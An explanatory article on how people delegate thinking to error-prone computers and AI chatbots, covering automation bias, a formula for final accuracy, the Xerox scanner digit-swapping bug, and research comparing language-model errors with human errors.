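# Relying on flawed computing systems for one's own thinking: errors, oversight and dependence

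## What it means to delegate one's thinking to a machine

Delegating one's thinking means letting a system produce a judgement, inference or decision that one would otherwise have to produce oneself. A driver does this when she follows the route on her phone, as does a doctor who accepts a program's finding that a scan is clear, or a student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot. People delegated their thinking long before computers, to physicians, lawyers and almanacs. Computers widened the range of questions people can hand over and cut the effort to almost nothing. Engineers and psychologists first studied the consequences in cockpits and control rooms, where autopilots and warning systems had taken over part of the crew's work, and research on chatbots has adopted much of their vocabulary. In both settings, the systems are right most of the time but occasionally badly wrong, and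 the person relying on them has to recognize the errors.

### One act of delegation, step by step

Suppose a traveller in Lagos plans to fly to Toronto, changing planes in London, and asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa for Canada. Something different can go wrong at each of four steps: she frames a question; the system answers; she accepts, checks or overrides the answer; and she acts on the result.

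She has already made a mistake in her question by not mentioning London, where some passengers need a visa just to change planes. Even a flawless answer about Canada could leave her stuck at the check-in desk. People also go wrong at this stage by delegating questions they should have worked out themselves. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) treats choosing what to delegate as a skill in itself, and points out that this skill matters more as AI systems take on longer tasks, because the user has fewer chances to step in and a mistake in the original instruction affects more of the work before anyone notices it.

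The system's answer may then be false, perhaps because the rules changed last month, or it may be true but omit the one thing that mattered. Next, the traveller reviews the answer. She can take it as it stands, check the consulate's page, or decide that she knows better. She may accept a wrong answer, reject a right one, or notice that an answer is wrong and replace it with another wrong one. Finally, she buys the ticket. She can still go wrong here by applying a correct answer to a case it didn't cover, such as booking for her husband, who holds a different passport.

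How much of this sequence a person has given away is separate from how much work the system does. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) distinguishes delegating execution from delegating "cognitive governance", meaning control over the goal, the standards, the stopping point and the final acceptance. A person can keep governance while the system does nearly all the operations, or lose some of it while the division of labour hardly changes, for instance by asking the chatbot what she ought to be asking.

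### Offloading, surrender and bad reliance

Psychologists use "cognitive offloading" broadly. *Cognitive Offloading*, a 2016 review by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, applies the term to any physical action that makes a mental task easier, including tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. In the narrower sense relevant to computing, a person gives a tool a limited task but still makes the judgements. A diner who splits the bill with a calculator still decides who owes what, and would notice if the calculator gave a total of four thousand pounds.

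In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave the name "cognitive surrender" to adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. For example, someone asks a chatbot which of two pension plans is better and signs up for the one it names without comparing them. Shaw and Nave set up the chatbot in their experiments to give wrong answers to some questions, but they write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best thing to do. The term describes how a person reached an answer, which may still be a good one.

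Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours judged by their results. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect outputs, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a closed road. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts delegating a decision that should not have been delegated. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output, for example when a driver ignores the satnav's warning of a jam and spends an hour in it. Trust is an attitude, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from reliance because one can occur without the other. For example, a clerk may distrust the office software but have to use it.

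Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid over other evidence. It produces two kinds of error, which Skitka calls commission and omission in *Automation*, a report for NASA. A writer makes an error of commission by letting a spellchecker change a surname that was right, and an error of omission by sending off "form" for "from" because no red line appeared under it. Complacency is paying less attention to a system that has usually worked, as when a driver whose car has kept its lane for months starts reading messages. Complacent people look away, whereas automation bias can occur even when the contrary evidence is in plain view.

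In Skitka's experiment, eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no alert, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for those without it. On six others its advice contradicted the instruments, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aid caused errors that would not otherwise have happened, but it was still worth having, because students with it averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it.

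Much of this vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into four categories. Three of these are *use*, the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation; *misuse*, overreliance that leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions; and *disuse*, the neglect of automation that could have helped. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See give real examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

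Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse mainly to false alarms, which designers cause when they overlook how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand occasions, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of the occasions without one. About ten in eleven alarms will then be false. An operator who learns to ignore that detector is responding sensibly to a badly set threshold.

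*Abuse*, the last of the four, happens before the operator starts work. Designers automate a function, and managers install the automation, without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with it, so those people are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. For example, a firm might have software draft its replies to complaints and give one clerk forty seconds to approve each. If the clerk approves the drafts without checking them, that is misuse, but the firm has made it almost inevitable. Parasuraman and Riley say that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse.

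### The accuracy of the final answer

Three rates determine how often the person ends up with the right answer. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects (the catch rate), and *f* the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones (the spoil rate). A final answer is right either because the system was right and the person left it alone, or because the system was wrong and the person repaired it:

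final accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e·d

If a system gets 10% of questions wrong, and a person corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers, then 93.2% of the final answers are correct (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.932).

| Of 1,000 questions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right: 900 | 882 left alone | 18 spoiled |
| System wrong: 100 | 50 corrected | 50 let through |

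If the same person would get 85% right working alone, delegation cuts their errors from 150 per thousand to 68, even though they miss half of the machine's mistakes when reviewing its answers. With these values of *d* and *f*, delegating is more accurate than working alone until the system's error rate reaches about 27%, which is why delegating is often sensible even though it sounds reckless. The formula also gives the right result for someone who ignores the system. If that person's mistakes are independent of the system's, they get 85% of the questions right whether the system was right or wrong, so *d* is 85%, *f* is 15%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

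Reviewing the answers improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, that is, if e·d is larger than (1 − e)·f. In the example, it corrects 50 and spoils 18. If the system improves until it errs on only 1% of questions and the reviewer stays the same, the reviewer corrects 5 answers in a thousand and spoils about 20, so accuracy falls from 99% to 97.5%. A reviewer who objected to everything would catch every error. For this sort of reason, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

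Actual spoil rates can be much higher than 2%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. In the first interface condition, participants kept a correct answer on 50.8% of all trials and corrected a wrong one on 10.9%, for a final accuracy of 61.7%. This means a catch rate of 44% and a spoil rate of 32%. With a richer interface, the spoil rate fell to 23%, but the catch rate also fell, to 36%, and accuracy reached 66.9%. Participants agreed more readily but were no better at telling good advice from bad. In both conditions, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the advice, which was right 75% of the time.

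The share of an AI's advice that a person follows is a poor measure of how well they use it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Together they score 100% if the person rejects only wrong answers and replaces them with right ones, but 33.3% if the person rejects only right answers.

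To measure these rates, experimenters have to separate following advice from already agreeing with it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has people answer before they see the AI's recommendation and counts only the cases where their answer differs from it. Over-reliance is then the share of wrong recommendations that people switch to, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that they do not switch to. These measures resemble 1 − d and *f* but are not identical to them, because they leave out the questions on which person and machine agreed from the start, including those on which both were wrong.

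### Errors that matter and do not show

The formula gives every error the same weight. The 68 errors that remain in the example could still do more damage than the 150 they replaced if the system makes some mistakes that no person would have made. For someone who delegates, a flaw is serious when it leads them to act harmfully and nothing in the output reveals it. A calculator that displays "error" when asked to divide by zero has failed harmlessly, but one that returned a plausible wrong number would be dangerous. Language models can fail in this second way. Ibrahim and colleagues note that they can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact.

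Peh and colleagues use a stricter test for marking examinations, in which a serious failure must meet four conditions. It must appear in the delivered work or in the record of how the candidate used the AI. It must be something that would lead the recipient to act wrongly or would harm the organisation. A marker must be able to point to it, and a competent person working without AI would practically never have made it. The last condition is fair to candidates but too narrow for anyone who depends on the answer, because a missed drug interaction harms the patient whether or not human doctors miss it too.

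### How delegated thinking differs from delegated labour

A man who sends his shirts to a laundry can see a stain on the collar without knowing how to remove it. If he has a contract translated into Japanese, he can't check the result in the same way, because he would need the knowledge of Japanese that he lacked when he delegated the job. In the formula, the catch rate depends on the competence that delegation replaces, and that competence may fade if the person stops using it.

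Earlier tools mostly still required people to use that competence. Peh and colleagues observe that a calculator does not decide what to compute and a book does not apply the facts it holds, whereas an AI assistant can often complete the whole task. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which concerns AI agents in social science, argues that every stage of a project therefore includes some work to delegate and some to keep. It rates running an analysis as fit to delegate and developing theory as unfit, and warns that researchers who delegate everything may publish errors they cannot detect. The ratings are based on argument, not tests, and any list of what machines should not attempt soon becomes outdated. The warning would still apply if the list changed, because researchers' ability to detect errors depends on what they know.

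People can often check work they could not have done themselves, provided the check does not require the ability they lack. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, however hard it was to solve, and a traveller can read a consulate's page without being an immigration lawyer. Doing the work oneself also does not guarantee understanding it. Peh and colleagues cite research from 2021, before chatbots were in general use, in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test.

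Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, gave an early warning against handing judgement to machines in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist through simple pattern-matching, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. His objection applies even to machines that make no errors. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on Weizenbaum and ELIZA, reproduces the passage in which he argues that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks", since even their correct decisions would rest on grounds that no human being should accept.

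In a 1972 article, he made a more practical point that can be taken seriously even if one rejects that conclusion. He argued that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has a basis for challenging it. For example, if an official passes on a machine's refusal that she could not have worked out herself and cannot explain, the applicant has no one to argue with.

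## How machine errors differ from human errors

"To err is human; to really foul things up requires a computer" is a newspaper joke from 1969. This Day in Quotes' *To err is human* gives the columnist Bill Vaughan as its earliest known source. People often credit it to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, but it does not appear in his books. Its opening words translate a Latin proverb, to which Alexander Pope added "to forgive, divine" in 1711.

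Errors in conventional software tend to differ from human errors in scale and repetition. A clerk who miscalculates an electricity bill overcharges one household and will probably get the next bill right. A billing program with the wrong tariff overcharges every household on that tariff, every month, until someone notices. This pattern fits language models less well, because their errors come about differently.

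### Software faults and model errors

A conventional program follows rules written by a programmer. When it goes wrong, the cause is usually a rule that doesn't match what the programmer intended or what the job required. The program will normally fail in the same way whenever it gets the same input, which helps an engineer find the faulty rule, correct it and confirm that the fault has gone. People can still mistake a software fault for a human one, as the British Post Office did when it prosecuted branch managers over losses that its faulty Horizon accounting system had reported.

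A language model's mistake can't be fixed by correcting a single rule, because training adjusts billions of numbers and each answer depends on a great many of them at once. Answers also usually involve some random choice among the likely words. When a model gives the wrong date for a treaty, the software that runs it has worked as designed. Developers can lower the error rate with further training, but that training may also cause the model to get answers wrong that it used to get right.

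Software faults and wrong answers from a model can occur in the same system at very different rates. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put simple questions to 18 models a total of 58,752 times. The surrounding software failed five times, while the models gave more than 5,500 wrong answers.

### The Xerox scanners

In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found a serious fault of the conventional kind in a Xerox WorkCentre. He had scanned and printed a construction plan, and the copy gave the area of one room as about 22 square metres and that of a much larger room beside it as 14. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also describes a table of costs in which a 65 had become an 85. That error was noticed because the numbers in such tables normally run in ascending order.

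To keep files small, the Xerox scanner cut the image of the page into patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, saved one patch from each group and reused it wherever a member of the group had appeared. If the matching was too loose, a small 6 could be grouped with an 8, and the saved file would show a crisp 8 in its place. A lossless version of the method also saves the differences between each patch and its stand-in, so that the original can be rebuilt, but Xerox's machines seem to have skipped that step. Kriesel had switched text recognition off, so the error came from replacing one patch of the image with another, not from misreading the digit.

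Most bad copies have visible flaws, such as smudges or faint patches. In these scans, the wrong digits were as sharp as the right ones, so a reader could catch them only by knowing something about the rooms or prices. Scanning the page again was an unreliable check, because one of Kriesel's machines made the same substitutions every time. Another model produced different wrong numbers on each run.

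Xerox took almost three weeks to work out what was wrong. Its support staff did not know that characters could change. After Kriesel published his findings, a vice-president told him that the company did know, and that its manual, about 300 pages long, mentioned the problem in connection with the "normal" compression setting. Xerox then assured customers that the factory settings were safe, and HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* carried a correction explaining that users would have to change two settings to see the problem. Within days Kriesel had produced swapped digits using the recommended compression and a higher resolution than Xerox required. On 12 August the company confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could affect all three compression settings and required a patch for hundreds of thousands of machines.

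Once a software fault is found, one patch can fix every machine that receives it, whereas a hospital that wants its nurses to stop confusing two similar drug names has to train each nurse, including new ones. Xerox wrote a patch that removed the pattern matching and released the first versions within a month of Kriesel's complaint. But the company sold its machines through many separate dealers and had no central list of customers, so nobody could tell how many machines had received the patch. The patch also could not restore the correct digits in eight years of scans, because the files no longer contained them. A company that runs its software on its own servers does not have to track which customers have the patch, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the wrong answers.

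### The claim that AI mistakes are weird

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that language models' errors stand out for their weirdness, not for their number or the harm they do. Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, are interested in which safeguards will work.

| | Human errors | Language model errors |
|---|---|---|
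| Where they fall | At the edges of a person's knowledge | Anywhere, including on things everyone knows |
| Clustering | One calculus mistake suggests more to come | No clustering by topic |
| Timing | More when tired or distracted | Seemingly random |
| Sign of ignorance | Often an "I don't know" | As confident when wrong as when right |

They write that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Someone who uses one for business advice therefore has to check its grasp of basic concepts as well as profit margins, because it may make mistakes even about what money is.

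The essay concedes that some machine errors resemble human ones. Rewording a question can drastically change a model's answer, but opinion pollsters see the same thing in people. Models also tend to guess familiar names, such as "America", when the right answer is a more obscure place, much as people reach for whatever comes to mind first. The essay offers only examples, not measurements, but researchers have since measured most of what it describes, often on newer models.

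### Where the errors fall

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 18 models' accuracy varied with the kind of question, averaging 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on questions about what is in a picture. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions came with a picture.

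People tended to struggle with different kinds of questions than models did. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people, who were least accurate on the mathematical and rule-following ones (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so categories that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The researchers had chosen only questions that tripped up at least one model, so the order of the categories can be compared between people and models, but their accuracy levels can't.

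These models' errors therefore do cluster by subject, contrary to what Schneier and Sanders claimed. But they were right that a person's experience of human mistakes is a poor guide to where the errors will be. For example, someone might check a model's long division but trust it to count the chairs in a photograph, when the model is more likely to get the count wrong.

The errors are much more scattered within one kind of question. The questions come in families of four versions that differ only in details such as names or layout. A pupil who cannot do long division will fail most long-division problems, but a model that failed one question in a family usually got the other three right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered correctly on all sixteen tries (four at each version) in 80.5% of families. The figure would have been 77.4% if its failures on the four versions had been unrelated,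 so failure on one version was a weak predictor of failure on the others. Kelly and colleagues gave people only one version from each family, so there is no comparable human figure.

Other evidence suggests that people reason less consistently than the calculus example implies. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on completing short everyday stories. When Ali turns on the stove with the soup on it, nearly everyone sees that the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, the better answer is that it gets colder, but both people and models often missed this. People were also more accurate about compass directions when a story mentioned a city than when it mentioned a painting, although the geometry was the same. Overall, people got 71% of the answers right.

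### Whether the same error comes back

A billing program with the wrong tariff makes the same mistake every month. A language model that gets a question wrong may get it right a minute later. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each type by splitting it into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and approaches 1 if nearly all of its error comes from variance.

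Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each is wrong 10% of the time. System A always fails on the same tenth of the questions. Its score on those questions never varies, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. System B has a 10% chance of failing on any question. Its average score on each is 0.9, which gives a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01 and a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Variance makes up 90% of its total error, so its error-incoherence is 90%.

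Both systems have a 10% error rate, but users need to handle their errors differently. If a user asks System B each question three times and takes the majority answer, its error rate drops to 2.8%, provided the three tries are independent. System A will give the same answer all three times, so its error rate will stay at 10%.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, general knowledge and programming tasks. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter. This is partly because harder questions need longer reasoning, but the pattern also appeared among answers to the same question. Answers that followed unusually long reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were more scattered.

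Hägele and colleagues compared different sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on questions sorted by difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent, but on the hardest, the share of error due to scatter, or variance, stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to head for the right point sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

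As models improve, asking an easy question again becomes less useful because a larger share of the remaining errors will be repeated. On hard questions, two answers are more likely to differ, which is a warning sign. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Averaging is also hard to apply to a system that takes actions, because some actions, such as deleting a file, cannot be undone.

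Hägele and colleagues asked whether very capable AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by something more like an industrial accident. They concluded that the accident was more likely on hard tasks, but all the tests behind that conclusion had clear targets. They warn that bias, or consistent error, could dominate where developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective.

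Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged across models from late 2026, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
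| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were spread randomly, with the same small risk on every try, it would get all sixteen tries right in only about 49% of families (0.956 to the power of 16). It got all sixteen right in 80.5% because many of its errors recur on the same few questions. The table counts refusals as failures, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score in the last column by about four points.

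Inconsistency is also a problem for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the same tasks five times each. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how the models choose words. All the models still had low consistency, succeeding on some runs of a task and failing on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

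Human error is systematic too, in that people tend to repeat their mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later asked them again the questions they had got wrong. The two sets of results correlated at 0.60, and some participants defended their wrong answers. A person who holds a mistaken belief is therefore more like System A than System B.

### How errors spread

A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug passes that belief on to her own patients, and her colleagues probably have different mistaken beliefs. If a widely used model consistently gets a question wrong, everyone who asks that question gets the same error. Switching to another company's model may not help, because different models often fail on the same questions.

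Errors can also build up over a single long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices a slip, will finish a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, examine how closely real systems follow this pattern by dividing the length of task a system completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time. If the risk of failure is the same at every step, the ratio is about 0.32. If the risk falls as the work goes on, for example because the system notices and repairs its slips, the ratio is lower.

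The figure is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards and 0.04 for people. Over the same period, the tasks that the best models complete half the time grew from ones that take a person 4 minutes to ones that take 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues infer that models now make far fewer errors per step but have not become better at recovering from them, and that people recover better because they monitor their own work. The gap may also exist because some of the people tested were much more skilled than others. The skilled ones would then be the ones who finished the long tasks, and the figure for people would be low even if nobody corrected an error.

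### Whether ignorance shows

Schneier and Sanders write that a language model is just as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right. Newer models sometimes express doubt. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The models very rarely declined to give any definite answer. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so users cannot judge from these figures how much a hedge means. If a model hedged on 39% of its wrong answers and 39% of its right ones, its hedging would not help users tell them apart.

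Rabanser and colleagues measured this more directly by asking agents, after each task, how confident they were of having succeeded. They distinguish calibration from discrimination. A well-calibrated model succeeds, for example, on 80% of the tasks for which it gives 80% confidence. A model discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it got right than to those it got wrong. Suppose a model handles 100 insurance claims, gets 80 right and gives 80% confidence for every one. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't help a supervisor who has time to check only 20 claims decide which ones to check.

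Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, so users can now put more trust in a model's overall estimate of its own reliability. Discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks. On GAIA, a set of open-ended research and file-handling tasks, it had not improved, and in some of the newest models it had worsened. On open-ended work, a model's confidence is therefore still a weak guide to which answers are wrong.

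People do not always admit ignorance either. When Kelly and colleagues tested a candidate question about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

### Whether an observer can make sense of the error

Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a small web application for practising chess endgames in which one move wins. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, with a board and pieces that a player could drag, but they often set up impossible positions, such as one with Black already in check on White's turn. Mineault and colleagues remark that a novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but would have made sure that the endgames worked. They call this kind of failure "alien", and it closely resembles that of an adviser that forgets what money is. This was a single task, however, and they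 expect later models to manage it.

Many model errors are more ordinary, and a hurried person makes similar ones. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the wrong answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched together on a ring, were a common cause. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or had accepted a false premise.

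LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the reasoning behind wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they had a language model propose small changes to a program that solves the puzzle, and they kept only the altered programs that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the human errors they considered and about half of the machine errors.

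The recovered programs show that when people made mistakes, they tended to settle on a rule that was too simple. The programs for wrong answers were about 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% when the researchers applied the same procedure to right answers. About a fifth of the modelled human errors came from rules that fitted some of the examples but not all. One such rule picked the rightmost object in the grid instead of the rarest. It happened to work for the first two examples but failed on the third. The reasoning models that LeGris and colleagues tested oversimplified in similar ways. However, the search began from the correct program, so it was bound to favour near misses. Any bizarre errors would be in the half that it could not reproduce.

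People and machines can make the same general kind of error on different cases. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an experiment in which people and image-recognition models named the objects in pictures distorted by blur, noise or low contrast. They sorted the distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy, to compare people and models at similar levels of difficulty. They then measured whether two viewers, human or model, failed on the same pictures, and whether they gave the same wrong name when both failed.

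One person's mistakes in identifying pictures predicted another person's responses much better than they predicted any model's. When the distortion was mild, people tended to misidentify the same pictures and often gave the same wrong name, as if the same misleading features had fooled them all. Some of these features fooled the models too. When the distortion was severe, people's errors became more individual, and once a picture was unrecognisable, their errors showed almost no agreement.

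Xu and colleagues tested older systems, of which the models trained on both pictures and text were the most human-like. Newer models may still make different errors from people. In Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday stories, the model whose errors best matched people's was a small one that got only 61% right. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and 90%, well above the human average, but their pattern of errors was less like the human one. A more accurate model's errors may be harder for its users to anticipate.

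### Defences against human error

Schneier and Sanders point to the many precautions that societies have developed against human mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers before they tire, surgical teams mark the limb they will operate on, and nurses count the instruments before the surgeon closes the wound. These precautions took deliberate work to establish, even though they look like common sense, and in medicine much of that work is recent.

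*To Err Is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 1999), a report from the Institute of Medicine, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in the United States. It opens with patients such as Willie King, whose surgeon amputated the wrong leg, and Ben Kolb, an eight-year-old who died after a drug mix-up during minor surgery. The estimates extrapolate from two studies, one in Colorado and Utah and one in New York, to all 33.6 million US hospital admissions in 1997. The range is wide mainly because 6.6% of injuries caused by treatment were fatal in the Colorado and Utah study, compared with 13.6% in the New York study.

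The report's main argument is that blaming the person who made a mistake does little to stop the next person from making it. Kohn and colleagues wanted hospitals to design their procedures so that errors would be harder to make. They judged health care to be a decade or more behind other high-risk industries. Aviation had worked on safety systematically since the Second World War, and by the early 1990s the fatality rate of US airlines was less than a third of its mid-century level. Kohn and colleagues called for a national centre for patient safety, mandatory reporting of errors that cause death or serious harm, and confidential reporting of lesser ones. They aimed to halve errors within five years.

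Each of these defences suits a particular human failing. Rotating dealers guards against fatigue, which a language model does not suffer from. Schneier and Sanders suggest a defence that suits models better, which is to ask the same question several times in slightly different words. A human expert would not tolerate this for long. By Hägele and colleagues' analysis, it should remove much of the scatter in a model's answers but leave the consistent errors. Someone has to notice those errors and report them to a person who can act on them. Xerox's scanners had been swapping digits for eight years when Kriesel complained, and the support staff he spoke to were amazed to hear of it.

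## Why people accept wrong answers

A reader of Kriesel's scans could hardly have spotted a wrong digit, because it looked as sharp as the right ones. But people also accept wrong answers when the evidence against them is on the same screen. This happened in the flight simulation described earlier, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published as *Does automation bias decision-making?*

### The flight simulation

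During eight flights of about eight minutes each, the students had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Some of the students had an automated aid. They knew that only the aid could be wrong, so they had every reason to believe a gauge when the aid contradicted it.

The aid failed on twelve of the 100 events. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed its six wrong recommendations 65% of the time. According to Skitka's NASA report on the experiment, almost a quarter of them followed the wrong advice all six times, and only one never followed it.

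The students did not think the aid was infallible. After flying, they estimated, on average, that 82% of its instructions had been correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that the aid had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more of its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.66). But they also answered that question after flying, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

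Aviation Today reports several explanations from Skitka. People prefer the easiest route, and checking a gauge takes effort. They work less hard when they share a job with others, and may treat the computer as another crew member. They may also defer to it as an authority, especially if they think it is smarter than they are. The experiment did not test these explanations against one another.

In Skitka's 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those with it only on the twelve events where the aid failed, though the abstract omits this qualification. On those events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 5.6 on average, and those without it to about 11.8. On the other 88, students with the aid got 83.0 right and those without it 71.9. Across all 100 events, students with the aid therefore gave about five more correct responses.

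Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a later questionnaire, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

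### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The cockpit aid only issued alerts and instructions. A chatbot can also give reasons and answer questions that the user would otherwise have to think through. Shaw and Nave asked how having such answers available affects people's own reasoning. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning done by a machine, and suggest that its fluent answers can stop people from deliberating at all.

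They tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five. Participants with access to AI had a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the same page as each puzzle. They could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in the final answer themselves. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short justification.

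In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

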